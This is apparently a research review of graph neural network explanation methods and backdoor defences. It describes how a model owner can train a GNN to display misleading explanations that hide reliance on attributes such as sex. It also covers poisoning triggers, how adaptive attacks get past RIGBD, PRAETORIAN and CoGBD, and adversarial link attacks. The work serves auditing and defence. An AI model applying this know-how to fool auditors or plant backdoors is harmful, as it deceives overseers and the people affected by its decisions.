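A self-explainable GNN has two parts. An extractor $e$ reads the input graph $G$ and selects a subgraph, and a classifier $g$ predicts the label from that subgraph:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The subgraph may not contain the reasons for the prediction, even though it is the only part of the graph the classifier receives. The extractor processes the whole graph, so it can infer the label itself and encode it in its choice of subgraph.

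Suppose a lender represents each loan application as a small graph with nodes for the applicant's income, sex, address and phone number. The extractor requires an income of at least 30,000 from men and 50,000 from women. It selects two nodes if the applicant meets the requirement and one node otherwise. The classifier counts the nodes it receives and approves the loan if there are two.

| Applicant | Income | Explanation | Decision |
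|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 40,000 | Address, phone number | Approve |
| Woman | 40,000 | Address | Refuse |
| Woman | 60,000 | Address, phone number | Approve |
| Man | 20,000 | Address | Refuse |

The lender's decision depends only on income and sex, but an auditor reading these explanations would conclude that the lender decides by address and phone number and ignores sex. The classifier only counts the selected nodes, so their content makes no difference.

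Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, call an explanation degenerate if it encodes the label but is unrelated to how the model infers it. They prove that five self-explainable designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN) can predict perfectly while producing degenerate explanations. The proof uses an anchor set, which contains one node for each class. Every graph contains all of these nodes, so they cannot help to tell the classes apart. However, the extractor can select the node that stands for the correct class, and the classifier can then predict the class from that node. Training does not discourage this solution, because the loss rewards correct labels and small explanations, and a single node that encodes the label provides both.

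The proof assumes that every graph has one correct label and that the extractor's scores are all-or-nothing. It shows that a degenerate solution exists, but not how often training finds it. The anchor set is the simplest case. If no node appears in every graph, the extractor can use groups of nodes or larger subgraphs as its code.

### Concealing what a model uses

A model's owner could exploit this. Azzolin and colleagues trained three model designs to display preselected explanations that were irrelevant to the task. They used four datasets: a synthetic one, MUTAG, handwritten digits converted to graphs, and sentences labelled by sentiment. The chosen explanations were background pixels for the digits and punctuation marks for the sentences.

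In 11 of the 12 combinations, the displayed explanations matched the chosen ones with an F1 score above 92%. Accuracy never fell more than two percentage points below that of normally trained models, and in a few cases it rose, so a customer who checked only accuracy would notice nothing. In a further experiment, the models' explanations were close to what a human expert would expect but left out attributes that the models also relied on. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on sensible attributes.

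The paper's warning that an owner could hide the use of sex or race is an extrapolation, because the four datasets do not describe people. It is reasonable, though, since the method does not depend on what the hidden feature means. The owner needs control over training, which a company selling predictions from its own model would have. An auditor with enough access to run an explainer such as GNNExplainer on the whole model, including the extractor, would not have to rely on the built-in explanation.

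### Which metrics miss it

The synthetic dataset illustrates how a faithfulness metric fails. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node without any links. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red and 0 otherwise. A degenerate model can select the green node for label 0 and the violet node for label 1.

Suppose a graph has five red nodes, three blue nodes and one green node. The model predicts 0 and outputs the green node as its explanation. If the green node were the reason, changing other parts of the graph would not affect the prediction.

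| Change to the graph | Red and blue nodes left | New prediction | Result for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete links at random | 5 and 3 | 0 | Passes |
| Delete everything except the green node | 0 and 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Delete four of the red nodes | 1 and 3 | 1 | Fails |

Each existing metric makes only certain kinds of change, so a degenerate explanation can pass if the model ignores those changes. Azzolin and colleagues tested this on the models they had manipulated. They knew these models' explanations were unfaithful, so a good metric should have rejected nearly all of them.

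| Metric | What it changes | Where it rejected almost none |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Deletes the explanation | MUTAG |
| Infidelity | Deletes everything else | Sentences |
| Robust infidelity | Deletes random links outside the explanation | Synthetic graphs |
| Sufficiency by swapping | Replaces everything else with parts of another graph | Synthetic graphs |
| Counterfactual fidelity | Perturbs the explanation and the rest | Synthetic graphs |

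Fidelity can be misleading here because deleting the violet node from a graph with label 1 removes the extractor's means of signalling, which may change the prediction. Under fidelity, that change would count as proof that the violet node mattered.

The paper's own metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), allows any deletion that leaves the explanation $R$ in place. It looks for the largest change in the output:

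$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. Trying every $G'$ would take too long, so EST samples a fixed number, 50 in the experiments. Wherever an older metric had rejected almost none of the degenerate explanations, EST rejected at least about half. With more samples, its rejection rate rose to about 65%, while the other metrics levelled off at about 17% or did not improve.

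A calculation for the synthetic graphs suggests why the number of samples matters. Suppose each sample keeps the green and violet nodes and keeps each remaining node with probability one half. With five red and three blue nodes, 14% of samples would change the prediction, so at least one of 50 samples would almost certainly change it. With 60 red and 30 blue nodes, the chance that any of 50 samples would change it is about 2%.

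EST can also reject a faithful explanation, because deleting nodes may produce a graph so unusual that the model's output on it means little. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms to catch more unfaithful explanations.

### Degenerate explanations without manipulation

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the models normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. The table shows the share of explanations that EST and infidelity rejected.

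| Model and data | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by infidelity | What the explanations typically showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% | Background pixels |
| SMGNN, synthetic | 98.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% | Green and violet nodes |
| SMGNN, MUTAG | 77.9% | 75.2% | 61.9% | Single atoms |
| DIR, synthetic | 98.0% | 70.2% | 27.7% | Green and violet nodes |
| GSAT, MUTAG | 80.6% | 64.5% | 50.7% | Single atoms |
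| DIR, sentences | 82.5% | 49.5% | 37.8% | Punctuation and common words |
| SMGNN, sentences | 83.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% | Emotional words |
| GSAT, digits | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% | The digit |
| GSAT, sentences | 84.0% | 0% | 0% | The whole sentence |

A model's accuracy does not reveal this problem. On the sentences, DIR and SMGNN were about equally accurate, but DIR pointed to punctuation and SMGNN to emotional words. EST cannot detect irrelevant material that an explanation includes alongside the relevant parts. In the last row, GSAT passed every test by returning the whole sentence, which is sufficient for the prediction but does not show which words the model relied on.

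These results probably overstate how often degenerate explanations occur in ordinary use. For DIR, the researchers cut the share of nodes allowed in an explanation from 50% to 1% on the synthetic graphs and from 60% to 10% on the sentences. An extractor limited to 1% of the nodes can show little of what the model relies on. But designers are also tempted to set low limits, because people want small explanations that are easier to read.

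### Trivial explanations

An explanation can also omit most of a model's rule without any sign of the omission. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) define a trivial explanation as the smallest subgraph for which the model gives the same label as for the whole graph. They prove that, for a perfectly accurate model with all-or-nothing scores, several common training objectives favour exactly these explanations.

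Suppose a bank is comparing two models that clear groups of accounts based on the payments between them. The lenient model clears a group if it contains at least one payment. The strict model clears it only if every account has taken part in a payment. If three accounts have all paid one another, both models clear the group, and a single payment is the trivial explanation for both. That explanation omits the strict model's requirement that the third account also take part in a payment.

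Collecting more explanations does not help tell the two models apart, even by searching for patterns across a whole class, because their trivial explanations are identical for every group that both models clear. Explanations of refusals are no more informative. If only two of the three accounts have paid each other, the strict model refuses the group because of the third, but the trivial explanation is any single account, including either of the two that did nothing wrong.

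A prime implicant explanation avoids this by meeting a stricter condition. The model must give the same label to the explanation and to every subgraph that contains it, and no smaller part of the explanation may have this property. For the strict model, such an explanation consists of two payments that together involve all three accounts. EST checks the same condition on a sample of subgraphs. Finding prime implicant explanations exactly is intractable in general, and they can be too large to be useful.

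When a label depends only on whether a certain pattern is present, trivial and prime implicant explanations are the same. This helps with finding backdoors, since a trigger is meant to decide the label by its presence. Trivial explanations are least informative about rules that involve counts, absences or the graph as a whole.

Even a correct trivial explanation may not show what to delete. In the lenient model's group of three payments, deleting the one in the explanation does not change the prediction, because the other two remain. Azzolin and colleagues therefore give the explanation a faithfulness score of zero. A defender would have the same difficulty if a graph contained two copies of a trigger.

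### Explainers for finished models

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are less exposed to signalling because they explain a finished model, which has not learned to read a code. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, show that the general principle behind these explainers would still allow it. The principle, called the graph information bottleneck, looks for a subgraph $G'$ that reveals the label $Y$ but little else about the graph:

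$$\min_{G'}\ I(G, G') + \alpha H(Y \mid G')$$

$I$ is mutual information, $H$ is entropy and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. An explainer could satisfy this objective by returning one arbitrary link for every mutagenic molecule and a different one for every safe molecule. The link would reveal the label, so $H(Y \mid G')$ would be zero, and the link would contain no other information about the molecule.

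The remedy is to replace $H(Y \mid G')$ with the cross-entropy between $Y$ and $f(G')$, the model's prediction from the subgraph. An arbitrary link would then score poorly, because the model does not use the code to predict $Y$. The objectives that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer optimize in practice already have this form, although it was adopted to save computation.

GNNExplainer can still mislead in other ways. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) shows that, because the method uses gradient descent, it pushes a link's weight towards 1 if increasing that weight always raises the predicted class's score, and towards 0 if increasing it always lowers the score. This condition is strong, but the analysis found that it holds surprisingly often in practice.

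Suppose four links contribute 5, 0.1, 0 and −3 to the score for approving a loan. Without a size penalty, GNNExplainer would give full weight to the first two, although the first contributes 50 times as much as the second. The fourth link, which counts against the applicant, would get a weight near 0. With a size penalty, the third link, which has no effect, would also get a weight near 0, so the explanation would not distinguish it from the fourth. If the fourth link revealed the applicant's sex, an auditor reading explanations of approvals would miss it. Running GNNExplainer again with refusal as the target label can identify such links.

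### Dependence on the random seed

GNN training and GNNExplainer both start from random numbers, which are set by a seed. The choice of seed should not affect which features an explanation marks as important. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested this on a deliberately easy problem, distinguishing two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes each. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, links connect random pairs of nodes. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, which produces a few large hubs.

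Each node had four features: its number of links, its neighbours' average number of links, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked) and its core number. The core number is the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a part of the graph where every node has at least $k$ links within that part. The study used three GNN designs with one to four layers, then repeated the experiment with another seed and with 16-number node representations. Every model reached 100% accuracy, but the importance of the features varied with the design, number of layers, representation size and seed. Only the clustering coefficient was consistently unimportant. Feature importance was also unstable when the models had to distinguish randomised versions of four real networks, with 100 graphs for each of three levels of randomisation.

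The paper also objects that GNNExplainer often ranked the core number or the neighbours' links above a node's own number of links, which theory suggests should matter most. This objection is weaker, because a model could separate Barabási–Albert graphs from Erdős–Rényi graphs very well by core number, and GNNExplainer would then be right to report it. In a Barabási–Albert graph where every new node adds three links, nearly all nodes have a core number of 3, while in an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same number of links, core numbers vary from about 1 to 4.

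The effect of the seed is also ambiguous, as Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge. A model retrained with a new seed may use different features, in which case different explanations would be correct. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by running GNNExplainer five times on each graph without retraining the model. The runs often disagreed, so at least some of the instability comes from the explainer. This may be part of the reason explainers did not consistently recover planted triggers.

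### What cross-checks can catch

Defenders of explanations can answer that a careful auditor would not rely on one run of one explainer. Repeated runs can expose the kind of instability that Di Mauro and colleagues found, but not an error that recurs every time. Retraining can help with self-explainable models. In the synthetic task, green can stand for either 0 or 1, so two degenerate models may use opposite codes. An auditor who saw the same node given as the explanation for opposite labels would know something was wrong. But this works only if the auditor can retrain the model, and an owner who wants to deceive can keep the code fixed.

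Using several explainers helps most when they work differently. GNNExplainer and edge gradients depend on much the same information, so their agreement adds little. SubgraphX, which uses only the model's outputs, would be a more independent check.

An auditor can also test an explanation against random links. In one benchmark, *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) masks the top-ranked 10% of the links around a node and measures whether this changes the prediction more than masking the same number of random links. He and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which explainers struggled to pass even this easy test on some datasets. They also cite studies in which deliberate changes to a graph disrupted its explanations.

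The most convincing way to check an explanation is to test it on new inputs. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) did this after its explanations suggested that a model recognised one class by only part of the correct pattern. The researchers built graphs that contained that part but did not belong to the class. The model misclassified a large portion of them, which confirmed the flaw independently of the explanation.

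The same approach would expose the lender in the first example. Changing only the recorded sex of the woman with an income of 40,000 would turn her refusal into an approval, whatever the explanation showed. However, the auditor would have to think of testing sex, and the explanations would lead them to test the address and phone number instead. An auditor can therefore use interventions to refute a misleading explanation more easily than to find what it omitted.

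### Choices that no metric settles

Even when a model isn't designed to mislead and the explainer is stable, auditors have to decide what makes an explanation faithful. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) found that an explanation can be highly faithful by one metric and unfaithful by another.

Some disagreement comes from different meanings of "removing" a link. Deleting a link changes the weights of a node's remaining neighbours, but setting the link's message to zero does not. A similar choice changed the infidelity in the five-node graph from −0.2 to 0.

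Di Mauro and colleagues ranked links by integrated gradients in two ways, one for each kind of removal, and scored both rankings under both kinds. In 10 of the 11 usable combinations of a dataset with a GNN design for which the distinction matters, the relative scores of the two rankings depended on the kind of removal used for scoring. In nine, each ranking did better under the kind it was built for. The two kinds gave the same results in all nine combinations with a design that adds up its messages, as the mathematics predicts. They do not consider either kind of removal the correct one and recommend reporting which was used.

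The purpose of an explanation raises a harder choice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse, which have to list the "principal reasons". Suppose a model refuses applicants who have high debts and a low income, and also those who have missed payments and a short work history. An applicant with all four problems could receive either of two notices:

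| Reasons listed | Would these alone lead to refusal? | Would the applicant be approved without them? |
|---|---|---|
| High debts, low income | Yes | No |
| High debts, missed payments | No | Yes |

The notice about debts and income scores higher on a sufficiency metric, and the one about debts and missed payments scores higher on a necessity metric. Both describe the model correctly. The first gives the applicant a complete reason for the refusal, while the second shows what to fix to get a loan.

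Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are not measurement errors, because faithfulness alone does not determine what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons should test that claim, or how to combine their results. They suggest justifying these choices by the explanation's purpose and the rules that govern it. When they applied this approach to a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons, the legal setting supported some of the bank's choices but did not settle others.

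## The case for finding backdoors without explanations

A defender who doubts explanations can instead look for a backdoor by directly measuring how poisoned training examples differ from clean ones. They differ in how quickly a model learns them, the activations (internal values) they produce, their features, and how much disturbing the input changes the prediction.

### Two methods borrowed from image models

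Activation clustering assumes that the network reaches the attacker's label differently for triggered examples than for clean examples of that class. The defender records each training example's activations in one layer, compresses them to a few numbers and splits the examples into two clusters. Guan and colleagues, who adapted the method to graphs, treated the smaller cluster as poisoned unless it held more than 15% of the examples, in which case they considered all the examples clean. If the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly, an attacker who poisoned a fifth of the data would therefore go undetected. In their tests, the method's accuracy ranged from 0.88 to 0.93, about the same as the 0.90 for flagging nothing.

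Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) sets aside the examples with the lowest loss early in training, because image models tend to learn triggers faster than ordinary content. Guan and colleagues tried this on AIDS and ENZYMES after one pass over the data, when the gap in loss between poisoned and clean graphs was widest. Of the 10% of graphs with the lowest loss, only 29% were poisoned in AIDS and 38% in ENZYMES. Picking graphs at random would give 10%, so low loss is a weak sign of poisoning. They suggest that a subgraph is harder to learn than a patch of pixels because its links also carry information, which is why XGBD adds an explainer.

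Graphs are also harder than images to check by eye. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, point out that people can often spot a mislabelled image, but can rarely tell a node's true label from its features and links. A trigger in a graph can have any shape or size and appear anywhere in it.

### RIGBD: dropping links at random

The first defences for node classification looked for trigger nodes that stood out, and attackers adapted. UGBA made its trigger nodes resemble the nodes they attach to, which defeated defences that cut links between dissimilar nodes. Removing outliers, meaning nodes unlike the rest of the data, still worked against UGBA, but a newer attack, DPGBA, trained its triggers to get past an outlier detector.

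Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, use a sign of backdoors that is harder for an attacker to avoid. If attaching a trigger changes a node's prediction, removing the link to the trigger should change it back. On OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, they found that dropping a trigger's link usually changed the prediction far more than dropping a clean link.

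Testing links one at a time is slow on dense graphs, and a trigger attached by two links survives the loss of either. Their method, RIGBD, therefore drops many links at once:

1. Train an ordinary GNN on the poisoned graph, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Drop each link with probability $\beta = 0.5$ and run the model on what remains. Do this $K = 20$ times.
3. Score each labelled node by how much its predictions changed over the 20 runs.
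4. Sort the nodes by score and take the top node's label as the attacker's target. Go down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and flag the nodes above that point.
5. Train a new model with a penalty for giving the flagged nodes the target label.

The score for node $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{p}_i^k\big)$$

where $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the prediction with all links, $\mathbf{p}_i^k$ is the prediction in run $k$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A trigger attached by one link drops out in 10 of the 20 runs on average. With two links it drops out completely in five, and with three in only two or three.

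Predictions for clean nodes should change little in the same test. In an ordinary GNN, if a node with eight neighbours loses four, its own share of the average rises from 1/9 to 1/5, and its prediction may shift without any trigger. RIGBD avoids this by leaving out the node's own features during the test. Every neighbour is equally likely to be dropped, so the average of the neighbours' features stays the same in expectation, though it can still fluctuate, especially for nodes with few links.

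Zhang and colleagues tested RIGBD against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on six datasets. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 75% and 100%. With RIGBD it was at most 0.34%, and clean accuracy fell at most 1.1 percentage points below the undefended model's. On Cora, for example, DPGBA's success rate fell from 97.7% to 0.01%, while clean accuracy rose from 83.3% to 85.2%. DPGBA's success rate was still 11% to 87% with ABL and 90% to 99% with outlier removal.

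On OGB-arxiv, RIGBD found 85% to 96% of the poisoned nodes (the labelled nodes to which the attacker had attached triggers), and at least 90% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $K = 2$, RIGBD found only 17% of the poisoned nodes, but the penalty in training still kept the attack success rate below 2%.

A weakness of the flagging rule is that it relies on the label of the top-ranked node. If a clean node with an unusual neighbourhood ranks first and the next two are poisoned nodes with a different label, the rule would stop at once and flag only the clean node.

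### PRAETORIAN: patterns inside a trigger and its influence outside

Yang and colleagues base their defence, PRAETORIAN, on the fact that a trigger has to outweigh the evidence from a node's genuine neighbours. An attacker can do this with many trigger nodes or a few very influential ones, and PRAETORIAN has a score for each case.

The internal-correlation score comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. This one hides some nodes' features and reconstructs them from the surrounding graph. Triggers repeat a pattern, so the hidden features of a trigger node should be unusually easy to reconstruct. The score is one divided by the reconstruction error.

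For the external-influence score, PRAETORIAN hides the features of node $i$, reruns an ordinary classifier and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Y_j \,\|\, \bar Y_j\big) + \mathrm{JS}\big(Y_j \,\|\, \bar Y_j\big)\Big]$$

Here $Y_j$ and $\bar Y_j$ are the predictions for neighbour $j$ before and after hiding node $i$'s features, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

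PRAETORIAN combines the scores and spreads them along the links, so that labelled nodes attached to a suspicious node become suspicious too. If the resulting scores fall into two separate groups, it draws the boundary at the largest gap among the top 10% of nodes. Otherwise, it flags nothing. It also ignores any label with fewer than five suspects near the top. It then searches around the remaining suspects for trigger nodes and trains a new model with a penalty similar to RIGBD's.

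The results on OGB-arxiv show why it needs both scores. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Internal correlation only | External influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA (random subgraphs) | 47.3% | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.0% |
| GTA | 93.7% | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | 99.0% | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| DPGBA | 92.3% | 0.0% | 92.7% | 0.0% |

The score that works best can also depend on the dataset. On PubMed, UGBA succeeded 54% of the time when only internal correlation was used against it and 4% when only external influence was used, the reverse of the pattern in the table. This may be because these attacks learn how to attach their triggers separately for each dataset.

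Across these four attacks and four datasets (Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv), PRAETORIAN reduced the average attack success rate from 85.0% to 0.55%, with a worst case of 3.7%. Average clean accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 67.9% without a defence and 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs. It found 95% of the poisoned nodes and 91% of the trigger nodes, with few false alarms.

Yang and colleagues also tested five attacks designed to evade PRAETORIAN. The most successful used a single trigger node, which has no internal pattern, and attached it only to nodes that already had the target label, to reduce its visible influence. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora, a version based on DPGBA succeeded 54% of the time before the defence and 18% after it. PRAETORIAN found only 26% of its trigger nodes. Another attack added random noise to the triggers. It needed at least 80 poisoned nodes or very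 large triggers to exceed 80% success, and either one reduced the model's clean accuracy by at least 10 points.

In the strictest test, the attacker trained triggers against a full copy of the defence. The attack success rate fell from 98% to 0%, but the attacker still did serious damage, because the defended model's clean accuracy was only 68%, compared with about 83% for a model trained on the clean Cora graph.

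The paper offers a proof that any effective trigger must show internal correlation or external influence. But the two scores only approximate the quantities in the proof, so the proof does not guarantee that PRAETORIAN will detect every effective trigger.

### CoGBD: triggers made of features alone

RIGBD cannot find a trigger that has no link. The SPEAR attack changes a few features of the target node itself and leaves the graph's structure unchanged. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* that dropping links changed the predictions for SPEAR's poisoned nodes no more than for clean ones.

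Their defence, CoGBD, is based on feature homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours:

$$H(v) = \mathrm{sim}\big(x_v,\ \mathrm{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

This covers both kinds of trigger because each can make a node less similar to its neighbours. Suppose a node and its only neighbour both have the features (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1. A feature trigger changes the node's features to (1, 1), and the similarity falls to 0.71. A subgraph trigger instead attaches a new neighbour with the features (0, 1). The neighbours' average becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the node's similarity to that average is also 0.71.

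On OGB-arxiv, clean nodes had an average homophily of 0.81 in the SPEAR test, compared with 0.09 for the poisoned nodes. On Flickr the figures were 0.32 and 0.31, so homophily alone would not separate the two groups there. CoGBD therefore trains an autoencoder to reconstruct both a node's features $x_i$ and its neighbours' combined features $m_i$. It ranks nodes by the error

$$e_i = \|x_i - \hat x_i\|^2 + \alpha\|m_i - \hat m_i\|^2 + \beta\|x_i - \hat m_i\|^2$$

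where $\hat x_i$ and $\hat m_i$ are the reconstructions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term corresponds to homophily. CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It cuts the links of flagged nodes that have no label, since these are probably trigger nodes, and penalises the labels of the others when training a new model. The penalty is meant to be heavier for more suspicious nodes, but the formula as printed gives the largest errors the lowest suspicion, so anyone reimplementing CoGBD should check the sign.

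The next table gives the results against SPEAR.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | With RIGBD | With CoGBD | Clean accuracy, no defence | With CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.3% | 62.3% | 0.0% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 92.8% | 90.0% | 7.3% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| Flickr | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 44.3% | 43.6% |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.6% | 96.6% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 67.2% |

CoGBD reduced the success rates of the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks from 93–100% to at most 2.9%. It lowered clean accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with the undefended model.

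CoGBD is much less precise than these figures suggest. Three percent of the OGB-arxiv training graph is about 4,000 nodes, but SPEAR poisoned only 565, so at least 86% of the flagged nodes were clean. Pan and colleagues measure detection by recall, which does not count false alarms. CoGBD also flags 3% of a graph that has no backdoor. This lowers accuracy by at most 0.8 points in their tests, but a defender cannot use CoGBD to determine whether an attack took place. PRAETORIAN could in principle be used for this, because it flags nothing when the scores do not separate.

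Pan and colleagues also present a theorem that every effective attack lowers average homophily, but their proof assumes most of this result. For feature triggers, it assumes that the change needed to reach the target class conflicts with the node's neighbourhood, and for subgraph triggers it assumes the fall in homophily itself. An attacker could violate these assumptions by choosing nodes whose neighbours already resemble the target class.

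CoGBD and PRAETORIAN also use reconstruction error in opposite ways, with CoGBD flagging nodes that are hard to reconstruct and PRAETORIAN flagging those that are easy. Both approaches can work, because a node that is unlike its neighbours can still be predictable from them if every trigger repeats the same combination. This could explain why CoGBD found all of DPGBA's trigger nodes when each trigger had one node but only 18% when each had five, since a larger trigger gives the autoencoder more of a pattern to learn.

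### Comparing the results

Each defence does best in its developers' own tests. Of the three, only RIGBD was tested in all three papers, and its results against DPGBA vary enormously.

| Dataset | Attack success in RIGBD's own tests | In CoGBD's tests | In PRAETORIAN's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.0% | 12.4% | 75.5% |
| PubMed | 0.0% | 1.6% | 95.9% |
| Flickr | 0.0% | 9.8% | 85.7% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.5% |

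Yang and colleagues attribute RIGBD's poor results to its sensitivity to the strength of the attack. When they reduced the number of nodes UGBA poisoned from 40 to 10 and changed one other setting, UGBA's success rate against RIGBD rose from 0.4% to 92%. Their main tests also used fewer poisoned nodes on Cora and PubMed than the tests in the other two papers. But the tests in all three papers used 160 poisoned nodes on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arxiv, so the number of poisoned nodes cannot explain the differences there. Those differences may come from how the attack attached its triggers. In the PRAETORIAN tests, DPGBA used three links per trigger on OGB-arxiv, and random dropping rarely removes all three.

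None of the three papers includes an explanation-based detector in its main comparison. Yang and colleagues left out defences for graph classification because these are designed to find whole poisoned graphs rather than poisoned nodes within one graph. XGBD and the seven-metric detector are both defences for graph classification, so their AUC and F1 scores cannot be compared with the attack success rates here.

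E-SAGE is a closer match, since it uses explanations to defend node classification. It left UGBA with a success rate of about 6% on Cora and PubMed, compared with between 0% and 4% for the other three defences in their developers' own tests. However, E-SAGE's figure includes nodes that truly belong to the attacker's class, which PRAETORIAN's excludes. RIGBD, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD need the training data and produce a new model, so a company that has bought a finished model without its training data could not use them, but it could still run E-SAGE on incoming nodes.

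### Is dropping links a form of explanation?

Removing one link and measuring the change in the prediction is almost the same as computing the fidelity of a one-link explanation, so the slow method that Zhang and colleagues started from is already a simple explainer. RIGBD's random version adds up the changes over all the runs without recording which links were missing, so its score can show that a node depends too heavily on something nearby but cannot identify what it depends on.

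A defender could keep that record and score each link by comparing the runs that included it with the runs that didn't. SubgraphX scores a subgraph in a similar way, by adding it to random coalitions, although 20 runs would give only a rough estimate for each link. PRAETORIAN's external-influence score already does something similar for nodes, but it measures a node's influence on the predictions around it, rather than starting from one prediction and looking for what influenced it, as an explainer does.

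Some objections to explanations therefore also apply to these two defences. Random dropping can miss a trigger attached by several links for the same reason that a second copy of a trigger can make fidelity misleading. Errors about individual links affect RIGBD less, though, because it only has to identify the poisoned node, not the part of the graph responsible.

CoGBD's detector never runs the classifier, so it is not an explainer in this sense. A misleading explanation cannot affect it, but it cannot distinguish an odd node that the classifier ignores from one that caused the classifier to learn a backdoor.

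## Whether explanations still help when an attacker alters the graph

RIGBD, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD look for poisoned training data, so they cannot find an edge that an attacker adds after training. Someone who suspects such an attack can examine the trained model, the graph and the prediction that looks wrong. An explainer might help, because the added edge caused the prediction and so should rank high in the explanation.

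### Finding the link behind a wrong prediction

Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, tested whether GNNExplainer can find links added by an attacker in two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer. They added the links with Nettack, which preserves general features of the graph, such as how many links nodes tend to have. They attacked 40 random nodes for each number of links a node could have, and changed the prediction in about 95% of cases. They then ran GNNExplainer on the attacked nodes and measured how high it ranked the added links. Its NDCG, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, was about 0.4 for nodes with few links, and they concluded that GNNExplainer could serve as an inspection tool.

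NDCG, which GNNUERS used to score recommendations, here scores the explainer's ranking of links and counts only the first 15 places. With a single added link at rank $r$, it equals $1/\log_2(r+1)$:

| Rank of the added link | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | Below 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0 |

A score of 0.4 therefore corresponds to fourth or fifth place for a single added link. With two added links, the score is less informative about their ranks, since fifth and fourteenth place together also give 0.39.

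How much work this saves an inspector depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Finding the added link among 60 takes about 30 checks on average in random order, so an explainer that ranks it fifth saves about 25. With 15 links, random order takes eight checks on average and the explainer saves three. A random order of 15 links would also have an average NDCG of 0.39, about the same as GNNExplainer's. Citeseer's nodes have only 3.5 links on average, so neighbourhoods as small as 15 links are probably common around the nodes for which GNNExplainer did best.

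Checking all of the victim's own links may even work better than GNNExplainer in this experiment. The attacker could add as many links as the victim already had, and attached all of them directly to the victim. This check would therefore find every fake link, and if the attacker added the maximum number, half of the links checked would be fake. In the main Citeseer test, GNNExplainer's top 15 links included about 1.5 of Nettack's added links on average and left out a third of them.

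Checking only the victim's own links would miss an attack on links further away, like the link D–E that affected C in the five-node graph. An explainer could be much more useful against such indirect attacks, but Fan and colleagues tested only direct ones.

The main test also included an attack that added random links from the victim to nodes of the target class, and FGA-T, which chooses links using the model's gradients. The table shows how often each attack produced the target label, and GNNExplainer's NDCG for the added links.

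| Attack | Citeseer success | Citeseer NDCG | Cora success | Cora NDCG | ACM success | ACM NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 54% | 0.39 | 63% | 0.34 | 64% | 0.37 |
| Nettack | 99% | 0.38 | 100% | 0.36 | 98% | 0.47 |
| FGA-T | 100% | 0.47 | 100% | 0.43 | 100% | 0.38 |

If GNNExplainer found links by their influence on the prediction, it should rank Nettack's links well above random ones. It did on ACM, a network of papers linked by shared authors, but not on Citeseer, and the difference on Cora was within the variation between runs. FGA-T's links ranked higher than random ones on Citeseer and Cora. The random links are an imperfect control because they changed more than half of the predictions, so they were often influential too. Still, the results suggest that part of the 0.4 comes from small neighbourhoods with many added links.

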